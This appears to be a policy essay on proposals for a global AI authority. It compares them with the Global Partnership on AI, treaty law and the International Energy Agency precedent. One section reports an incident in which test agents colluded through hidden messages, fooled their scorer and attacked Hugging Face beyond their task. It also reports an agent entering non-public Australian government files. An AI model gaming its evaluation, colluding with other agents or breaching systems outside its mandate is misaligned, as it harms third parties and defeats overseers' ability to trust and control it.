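# Proposals for a global authority to enforce AI safety rules, compared with the Global Partnership on AI

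## What a global AI authority would be for, and how much power it could have

A global AI authority is a proposed international body that would set or enforce safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No such body existed in December 2026. Advocates argue that national law alone cannot make advanced AI safe, but they disagree about what to build. Some want a new agency open to every state. Others want a coalition of willing states or a single developer that would take over the most dangerous work. A few want a world government. Opponents would leave authority with national governments. The bodies states have set up so far are much weaker than any of these designs. One is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments launched in 2020. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, hosts it. GPAI studies AI policy and advises on it, but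 cannot compel anyone.

### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed test, which makes it harder to write rules about them.

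Many proposals rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, which makes it convenient for regulators. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, and better methods keep producing more capable models with the same compute.

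American AI companies lead Chinese ones, probably by some months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which put the Chinese lag at up to nine months. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent in October, as The Business Times reported in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), but used a different benchmark. The best models of both countries score above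 80 on that benchmark, so it may have little room left to separate them, and the comparison predates Anthropic's November release.

### Three reasons for international rules

Advocates argue that harm from AI crosses borders, that a state that regulates alone may fall behind its rivals, and that the chips and the leading developers are concentrated in a few countries.

The most cited case of cross-border harm is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers worldwide use to share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of them, each supposedly sealed off from the rest. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,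 2026), a report for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reconstructs what followed. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents did so, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most of the effort went into fooling the program that scored the test. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

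The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and leaned on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts, so the totals are approximate. The UN panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

However, Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the attack most directly shows agents reaching another company's systems. A better example of an agent crossing a border came in September, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. The damage was slight, and an Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Biometric Update pointed out that these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached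 any customer. Australia can regulate AI products sold within its borders, but it has no practical way to supervise a test inside an American laboratory.

An American law could do that, and if Washington passed one, other countries might need no new authority. The suggested reason Washington might not is the risk of losing ground. In a September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. Companies face the same pressure from one another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that even worried developers fear slowing down because competitors could pull ahead, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Game theorists model this as a race in which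 each competitor can trade safety for speed.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that the size of its lead over China is what keeps the United States from pacing its AI development. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian attributes the reluctance mostly to fear, fed by poor information about China's strengths. This objection weakens the claim that a country which regulates alone would fall behind. It does less damage to the case for international rules, because a government that is never satisfied with its lead will not restrain itself alone, however far ahead it is on benchmarks. A common rule would help only if each side believed the other was keeping it.

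AI development is also concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company holding at least 80% of the world market at several stages: ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips.

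A handful of states and firms do nearly all frontier AI development, so most countries have to live with decisions made elsewhere. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models after a report that someone had got around a safeguard. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody for 18 days. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) notes that Washington also authorised a selective release to roughly a hundred institutions, all American. This concentration makes a global authority's job look manageable, because its rules would only have to cover those few states and firms, but they could also make it fail by staying out.

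### How a treaty binds a state

A state can easily stay out of a treaty, because international law rests on consent. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. States negotiating at a conference normally adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty binds only those that then agree to it. Sometimes a signature is enough. More often the treaty requires ratification, a later formal act. For a treaty in the strict constitutional sense, the US president first needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A state that has signed but not ratified must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

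A state that has not joined a treaty has no obligations under it unless it accepts them in writing. Otherwise, a treaty rule can bind that state only as custom, once states in general have come to treat the rule as law, which usually takes a long time. An AI treaty that the United States or China did not join would therefore place no legal obligations on that country's laboratories.

Parties can also leave a treaty, and most treaties set the terms for doing so. If a treaty sets none, the United Nations convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. That notice period is longer than the lag Tom's Hardware gave for Chinese models.

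Two further rules matter more for AI than for most subjects. First, if a party seriously violates a treaty, the convention lets the others suspend or end it, in some cases only by unanimous agreement. That works well enough for a trade deal, where the violator loses the benefits, but suspending or ending a ban on dangerous AI would free everyone else to build it too. Second, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. A compute limit that made sense in one year could be useless three years later, and each member could decline the new limit.

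Drafters can avoid the amendment problem by letting a body revise the limits by vote, which makes the type of body important. In an intergovernmental body, member states decide together and are bound only by what they accept. The UN is mostly of this kind. Annalena Baerbock, then president of its General Assembly, described the UN as "always the sum of 193 member states" and called agreement among them almost impossible (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). For example, the UN talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but in November 2026, in the fourteenth year of discussion, the meeting agreed only to keep talking until 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger.

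A supranational body can bind its members even when some of them object. The European Union is the main example. Its Council passes most laws with the votes of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population, and an EU regulation then applies in every member state, including those that voted against it. The EU's court can fine governments that disobey. Each member agreed to this arrangement by treaty when it joined and may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

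### Seven powers, from convening to governing

The powers that states might give an international body vary in how much they would limit the states' own freedom, from a little to a great deal.

| Step | Power | What the body may do | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convene | Bring states together to talk | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 2 | Advise | Assess evidence or recommend policies | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
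| 3 | Set standards | Write technical rules for states to apply | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| 4 | Inspect | Send its own staff to check compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| 5 | Punish | Impose penalties on states that break the rules | UN Security Council |
| 6 | Own the technology | Hold and run the technology itself | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
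| 7 | Govern | Make and enforce law over states and people | None worldwide |

For AI, states have mostly stayed on the lowest two steps. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027. AFP likened the UN's scientific panel to the IPCC in *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), and UN News (2026) described the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". GPAI belongs on the second step too.

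Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model for AI, according to the National Herald in *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats*. ICAO writes safety standards for civil aviation, and national authorities enforce them. Governments keep considerable freedom, since one that cannot or will not follow a standard may notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

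Inspection is a bigger step because it lets foreign officials into a country's facilities. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects facilities that handle nuclear material. Accascina, who wants something similar for AI, observes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart do test frontier models, but they are national bodies and rely on voluntary agreements with the companies. The power to inspect also does not include the power to punish, so when the IAEA finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member.

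The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September 2026 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). At the meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China each have a veto in the Council, so the strongest penalties in international law are unavailable against the two countries that hold 90% of the computing power the panel counted.

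At the top of the scale, a body can hold a higher power without holding all the lower ones. CERN has the sixth power without the fourth or fifth, since its member states jointly own and run its accelerators but it does not inspect or punish anyone. It also has no monopoly on particle physics, whereas an international AI developer with an exclusive right to build AGI would need someone to enforce that right. The European Union comes closest to governing, but only for 27 countries and within the fields their treaties assign to it. It has no army and depends on national police and courts to carry out most of its law.

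## The Global Partnership on AI: what it does and whether it could enforce rules

Nearly all the governments whose consent a global AI authority would most need already belong to GPAI, though China's does not. They have given it a secretariat, a network of experts and a base at the OECD, but no authority over themselves or over AI companies. Its history suggests that they kept it weak on purpose.

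### From a scientific panel to an OECD programme

Canada and France proposed the partnership in 2018, when Canada chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. They called it the International Panel on AI and modelled it on the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), an assessment of GPAI's first four years, both governments also saw it as a check on the free-market American approach to AI. At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported the panel.

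The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The word "panel" was dropped from the proposed name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As the United States had wanted, the OECD became the host and its 2019 AI Principles became the foundation. These principles call for inclusive growth, respect for human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety and accountability. They are part of an OECD recommendation, which is not legally binding.

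GPAI opened on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) lists them as 14 countries and the European Union. Five of the countries were in Europe (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia), three in North America (Canada, Mexico and the United States), and six in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, Korea, New Zealand and Singapore). Membership reached 25 in November 2021 and 29 a year later.

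The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran out in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to agree on a replacement but could not, according to GPAI's concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024). They extended the old agreement by six months and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting solution. The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's own AI work and keep its name. Members chose the merger in March 2024, and the partners announced it in New Delhi that July.

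The new partnership included all 38 OECD countries, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. It needed no treaty. GPAI's ministers approved the concept note by a written procedure in which silence counted as consent.

### Members, leaders and money in 2026

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing GPAI to 46 countries plus the European Union, by the OECD's count. Egypt has since accepted an invitation to join, according to Sada El-Balad's *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, and would be the 47th country. A new member must adhere to the OECD recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate competent experts. All existing members must then agree.

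A country may apply to join GPAI for reasons other than AI policy. Croatia's government approved a letter of intent in January 2026, and tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI* described GPAI membership as one of the conditions for Croatia's entry into the OECD.

Korea and Singapore co-chair the partnership in 2026. Their ministers, Bae Kyung-hoon and Josephine Teo, led a meeting of GPAI's council in New Delhi on 20 February, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Members met again in Paris in June and held a session on GPAI's future, according to Head Topics' *السعودية تشارك في الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي للمرة الأولى كعضو* (2026). Saudi Arabia's delegate asked there for practical tools that suit countries at different stages and for AI systems that serve more languages, including Arabic.

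The work programme has a similar flavour. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) lists its key projects:

- wider tracking of national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment;
- a better reporting system for companies that follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct;
- analysis of new developments, including AI agents;
- more open-source tools in a public catalogue of ways to make AI trustworthy;
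- a toolkit for governments that are writing AI policies;
- studies of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

The partnership's analysis of AI agents touches on the dangers that most worry advocates of a global authority, but none of its projects would restrict what a frontier developer may build.

GPAI gets most of its money from the OECD's core budget for AI, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members outside the OECD pay an annual fee, which fell from €54,000 to €20,000 with the merger. The OECD adjusts the fee for French inflation and charges €20,500 for 2026. Nine such members, counting Egypt, would together pay about €185,000 in a full year. The country that chairs the council normally pays for the council's meeting. Canada, France and Japan fund their own expert centres.

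### How a project becomes a report

GPAI has three governing bodies. Ministers meet in the Council, usually once a year, to set the general direction. The Plenary, in which officials from every member sit, meets at least twice a year and does most of the deciding. It adopts the work programme and budget, approves reports and admits new members. The Steering Group, which includes some of the member governments along with people from business, trade unions and civil society, prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but cannot take decisions. (Before the merger this was a steering committee.)

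The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a network of more than 500 experts below these bodies, drawn from government, industry, universities and civil society. Three centres support the experts by running pilots and practical projects: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo. The Montreal and Paris centres date from GPAI's first years, when they divided its four working groups between them. Montreal looked after responsible AI and data governance, and Paris looked after innovation and the future of work.

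Under the 2024 rules a report goes through five stages:

1. The Plenary includes the project in its work programme.
2. The secretariat drafts an outline with experts on the subject.
3. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
4. The secretariat writes the full report, again with the experts.
5. The Plenary approves the report and lifts its confidentiality, and the secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

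The Plenary decides by consensus, so any one government can hold up a report, including one on its own companies. Experts can avoid this by publishing under a separate "affiliated" brand, but they must first tell the members, who have three weeks to comment, and they get no money from GPAI's budget. These are ordinary precautions for an advisory body, but an inspectorate that decided by consensus could not report a government's violation without that government's consent.

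### What it has produced and who has used it

The partnership's output closest to frontier safety is the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participating companies report how they handle risks, using a common format so that outsiders can compare them. The framework is now at version 2.0, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series analysing the submitted reports. But reporting is voluntary, and companies describe their own conduct.

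GPAI also supports the OECD's database of AI policies, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments drafting a law can use it to look up what others have tried. The live data on computing capacity that ministers discussed in February could be more useful to a future authority, which would need to know who has enough chips to reach the threshold of any rule based on training compute.

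The best evidence that governments use such work comes from the OECD's side of the partnership. OECD experts helped write a definition of an AI system, and the European Union put a nearly identical one into its binding AI Act, where it determines which products the law covers. The experts belonged to a separate OECD network and did this work before the merger.

Egypt adhered to the OECD recommendation in 2021, the first Arab or African country to do so. The OECD later reviewed Egypt's policies against the principles and pointed out gaps. Sada El-Balad reported that the recommendation had shaped Egypt's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. In September 2026, eighteen months after the president had launched that strategy, Egypt's planning minister announced intensive work with the OECD on a national AI strategy. iAfrica's *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* could not establish whether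 the new strategy would extend or replace the old one.

At least one government, Egypt's, has used the advice more than once to plan how to adopt AI, though mostly before Egypt joined GPAI. Egypt has no frontier developer to restrain, so its example is weak evidence of whether the United States would accept advice to slow one down.

### How well it has worked

Brookings found three faults in the pre-merger GPAI. The first was structural. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and they put the substantive work under the centres in Montreal and Paris. Other members saw the two founders as being in control and never felt that the partnership was theirs.

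The second problem was money. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. Funding stayed uncertain, staff left often, and the early momentum faded.

Brookings gave most weight to confusion over GPAI's mission. Under its terms of reference, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, GPAI was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". Experts who joined thought that guiding meant recommending policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy elsewhere, such as in the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the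 OECD's own network produced the definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track incidents.

GPAI's defenders can fairly reply that its purpose was to advise, so it shouldn't be faulted for not regulating. On this view, it succeeded by bringing countries as different as India, Senegal and the United States together around one set of principles. Brookings itself called the near-doubling of membership in four years an impressive diplomatic achievement, and CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, judged that GPAI perhaps had the strongest state support of any international AI organisation. This defence answers the complaint that GPAI lacked power. But the governments had asked GPAI for tools, so it doesn't answer the complaint that GPAI produced few useful ones.

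Brookings expected the merger to fix all three faults, and there are some signs that it has helped. Countries are still applying, the budget is steadier, and members now participate as equals. In February 2026 ministers praised their own organisation, GPAI, for connecting research and policy. Outside praise has gone mainly to the OECD. In a draft resolution of September 2026, a committee of European parliamentarians welcomed the OECD's tools for monitoring AI policies and incidents (Karamanli, 2026, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*). For binding duties, the committee pointed to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a treaty it urged states to ratify. The convention had still not entered into force two years after it opened for signature.

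GPAI therefore stays at the advisory step on the scale of powers. Its work can feed into OECD recommendations, which brings it close to the next step, setting standards. When AI agents began escaping from their test environments, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* discussed what governments might do. GPAI could not have sent anyone to investigate what had happened inside OpenAI. METR's investigators could do so only because the company let them in.

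### What it would take to give GPAI more power

GPAI would need a different legal basis before it could enforce rules. A country joins by exchanging letters with the OECD, which gives foreign officials no right to enter a laboratory or read a company's records. The OECD itself has more legal power than GPAI uses. Its founding convention of 1960 allows its Council, where all member governments sit, to make decisions that bind them. A member can block a decision by voting no, or abstain and let it bind only the others. Some bodies exert pressure without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering from the OECD's headquarters. It relies on banks and governments to act against the states on its lists, and GPAI has no comparable means of pressure.

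Members would also have to consent, which the merger complicates. GPAI members from outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Singapore, have equal standing in GPAI with OECD countries such as Luxembourg, but no vote in the OECD Council. If the Council created a GPAI inspectorate, it would be deciding for partners it had promised equal treatment. GPAI's own Plenary would need a consensus of nearly fifty governments to create one, including the US government, which has already warned against global governance.

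GPAI has no inspectors. Its 500 experts are an informal community, and some work for the companies that an inspectorate would examine. They can advise on what a safety test should measure, but the people running it would have to be independent of those companies and have access to unreleased models and the computers that train them. The national AI security institutes in Britain and the United States have staff who can run such tests. GPAI could borrow them, though a Chinese or Indian developer might suspect that they still worked for the British or American government.

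Brookings estimated that any new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, which is about what a secretariat costs. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on checking nuclear material, so an AI inspectorate with permanent staff in several countries could cost many times the Brookings estimate. Both amounts are tiny compared with what AI companies spend, but far larger than the fees GPAI collects.

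China's absence is the hardest problem. A rule that covered every GPAI member would apply to most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, but not to Taiwan's chip factories or to China's share of that computing power, which is enough to support several developers within months of the frontier. To join, China would need the consent of every GPAI member, and the United States joined partly to isolate it. The principles are a lesser obstacle, since China and the rest of the G20 endorsed a version of them in 2019. Under the present rules, members could take the smaller step of inviting China as an observer, with no vote or duties, or to discuss a particular subject.

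### The International Energy Agency as a precedent

The OECD has housed a body with binding duties before. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut production and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies. Importing countries bid against one another for the remaining oil, and prices rose about fourfold. The United States then pressed other importers to organise, and in November 1974 they created the International Energy Agency (IEA) through two legal instruments.

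The International Energy Agency was founded through an OECD Council decision and a treaty. The decision set the agency up as an autonomous body within the OECD and gave it a staff. Finland, France and Greece abstained, but this did not block the decision. The treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, was made among 16 countries and set out the members' duties. France did not join until 1992. The agency could start work while national parliaments were still considering the treaty because the founders applied it provisionally.

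The treaty required each member to hold emergency oil stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net imports and later to 90. Members also had to prepare plans for cutting demand and to share oil in a severe shortage. If the agency's staff found that the group had lost, or was about to lose, at least 7% of its normal supply, the emergency measures would start unless the governments voted to stop them. This was unusual, because most international bodies act only after governments agree.

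The agency's voting rules also differ from GPAI's. Members' votes are partly proportional to how much oil they consumed when the scheme began. A weighted majority can take many decisions that bind the minority, which makes the agency supranational in a narrow field. It is otherwise intergovernmental, because new duties that go beyond the treaty still need unanimity.

| | GPAI | International Energy Agency |
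|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Political agreement and exchanges of letters | Treaty and a decision of the OECD Council |
| How members decide | Consensus | Weighted majority on many matters, unanimity for new duties |
| Main duty of members | Support non-binding principles | Net importers hold oil stocks worth 90 days of imports |
| How others check | Companies may report on themselves | Members report their stocks, and the agency reviews their readiness |
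| Penalty for breaking the rules | None | None |
| China's position | Outside | Associate, without the duty to hold stocks |

The same method could work for AI, at least on paper. The OECD Council would create an autonomous agency, with doubtful members abstaining. Willing states would sign a separate treaty requiring them to report large training runs and let the agency's staff test the resulting models. If the staff found a model dangerous, that finding could delay its release unless a large majority of members voted otherwise. This arrangement would remove the single-country veto that makes GPAI unsuitable for enforcement. Unlike the IEA, which only OECD countries can join, the agency would need to admit non-OECD countries so that India, Brazil and Singapore were not shut out.

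The agency's later record is less encouraging. In its first fifty years, its members never activated the sharing scheme. When they needed oil, they negotiated joint releases from their stocks instead, beginning with the Gulf War in 1991. Australia fell below the required 90 days of stocks in 2012 and stayed below for years without any formal penalty. Governments had accepted automatic rules and binding duties, but in practice they relied on discretion and peer pressure. That did little harm in the oil market, where a release agreed a week late still lowers prices, but an AI agency might not have a week to reach agreement.

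A more important difference is that oil stocks protect the country that holds them even if its neighbours hold none, so IEA members had good reason to keep their promise whether or not China joined. Restraint in AI gives members much less protection of this kind. A state that delays a dangerous model bears the losses from the delay, while a rival outside the agreement can build a similar model and gain ground. The IEA precedent shows that the OECD can house a stronger body, but not that such a body would work without China.

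### Four ways a new authority could relate to GPAI

A new authority could grow out of GPAI along the lines of the energy agency. It would inherit a secretariat, established rules for meetings and budgets, and members that include the United States, which could save years. But it would also inherit GPAI's reputation as a rich countries' organisation, and China would have little reason to accept inspectors from a body that had kept it out. GPAI might also suffer. Companies that now submit risk reports voluntarily would probably disclose less if the same organisation could use the reports against them, and governments that joined for help with AI policy might leave rather than accept inspections.

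Alternatively, the authority could be separate from GPAI and use it as a technical adviser. GPAI's experts could propose definitions and testing methods, and its data on incidents and computing capacity could help inspectors decide where to look. GPAI would need little new money and no treaty. However, all of GPAI's members must approve its reports, so a member government could soften a finding before the authority saw it. China would have no part in that approval and might therefore reject the advice. The UN scientific panel has wider support, and an authority that included China could more easily take advice from it. GPAI would suit this role best if most of the authority's members also belonged to GPAI.

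Brookings favours something like a third arrangement, in which new bodies work beside the old ones. It describes AI governance as a network of overlapping institutions with none in charge. It expects this network to adapt faster than a single organisation and to be harder for any one interest to capture. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* likens the alternative, a central authority of the kind that OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General have called for, to an "international traffic cop". Having new and old bodies work side by side would require the least of everyone, and it is close to what is already happening. Serbia and Brazil belong to GPAI and were among the 29 states that signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a Chinese-led AI organisation, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). That organisation had 38 founding members by November, according to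 EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

A network can share knowledge well but is poorly suited to stopping anyone. If a developer is about to train a model that several governments consider dangerous, one institution has to have the right to forbid the training, and the others have to know which one it is. GPAI and a new authority could manage this together only if the authority had that right under its own treaty and GPAI did not interfere. Otherwise a government that disliked the authority's rules could point to its good standing in GPAI as proof that it was acting responsibly.

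Finally, a new authority could replace GPAI. Governments would then have one body with one mandate, which would avoid the confusion that frustrated GPAI's experts, and they could invite China as a founding member rather than have it apply later. The savings would be small, though, because most of GPAI's work belongs to an OECD programme that its members would probably keep, and the risk would be larger. States might close a forum that the United States attends before they knew whether it would join the new one, and they would have neither advice nor enforcement until enough states had ratified the new treaty. Governments could avoid that gap by keeping GPAI open until the authority had members and inspectors and had completed its first inspection.

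## The case for national rules and talks between governments

Governments could also keep enforcement at the national level, without creating a new authority, and use talks and agreements to share information, compare methods and prevent misunderstandings. The US government takes this view, and Russia takes a similar one. Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that states should decide on controls over AI nationally and that any dialogue should be consensual, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

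### Courts, police and voters

A national government can search a company's offices, seize its computers, fine it and prosecute its directors. An international inspectorate would have to rely on some government to do these things.

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that a government can act far faster than the UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the suspension to a flaw that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found about a day earlier. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

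The process was poor, however. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic examined one demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government relied on an export-control law, and it is unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. Rasser objects that one company's unvalidated claims decided another company's fate, and calls this capture, which opponents of a world body expect to happen there too. Rasser still proposes a national remedy, in which Congress would set up a security review agency with defined emergency powers and protection from industry influence. Allied agencies might later recognise one another's findings. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law with fair and open procedures.

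National and global regulators can both be captured, but people can challenge a national one more easily. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order within 11 days. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts. Its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people, and American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of that immunity. States could write a right of appeal into the treaty creating an AI authority, as EU members did when they set up their court, but they would first have to agree on it.

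A government can also drop a bad rule quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a scheme that sorted countries into tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later, objecting that it put partners such as India in the second tier. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Klein and Patrick (2024), reports that China relaxed some of its AI rules for fear of holding back its industry. An ordinary treaty would have been much harder to change. Klein and Patrick also describe three approaches to the internet (market-driven in the United States, rights-driven in the EU and state-driven in China) and see similar divisions over AI. A single global rule adopted early would have had to favour one approach or require very little.

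This argument works well for harms that a country can recover from, such as a discriminatory hiring program. Other governments can see what happens and write a better law. The argument works badly for a loss of control over a very capable system, because the damage might spread before anyone learned from the mistake.

### The position of the US government

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the US position at a session on American AI exports in New Delhi in February 2026. He said AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). The alternative he offered was "real AI sovereignty", which he said means owning and using the best available technology rather than waiting until a country can build everything itself (The White House's *U.S.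 Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

The order to Anthropic came four months later and is somewhat at odds with that offer. The government of a country without a frontier developer has authority mostly over imported AI.

The US administration opposes working with international bodies on general rules for AI, but it is open to some cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that officials were talking with allies about joint responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

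Donald Trump repeated the position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September and asked the world to say "superintelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials now use that word for all AI, including systems far below superintelligence in the usual sense. The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council against a drift toward global governance. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports more of the speech. Kratsios said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so UN bodies should help states build expertise at home (The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

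The appeal to elected representatives would be more persuasive if Congress had legislated. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. The White House accord on superintelligence includes a commitment to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require anyone to inform a regulator. Trump has argued that the country needs no new rules specific to AI. Kratsios would answer that existing law already covers harmful uses, and breaking into someone's computers is indeed a crime whatever software the intruder uses. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and the national rules that would prevent it are still largely voluntary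 in the country with the most advanced developers.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Talks between the United States and China matter most to this approach because the two countries have nearly all the frontier developers. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to AI incidents. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

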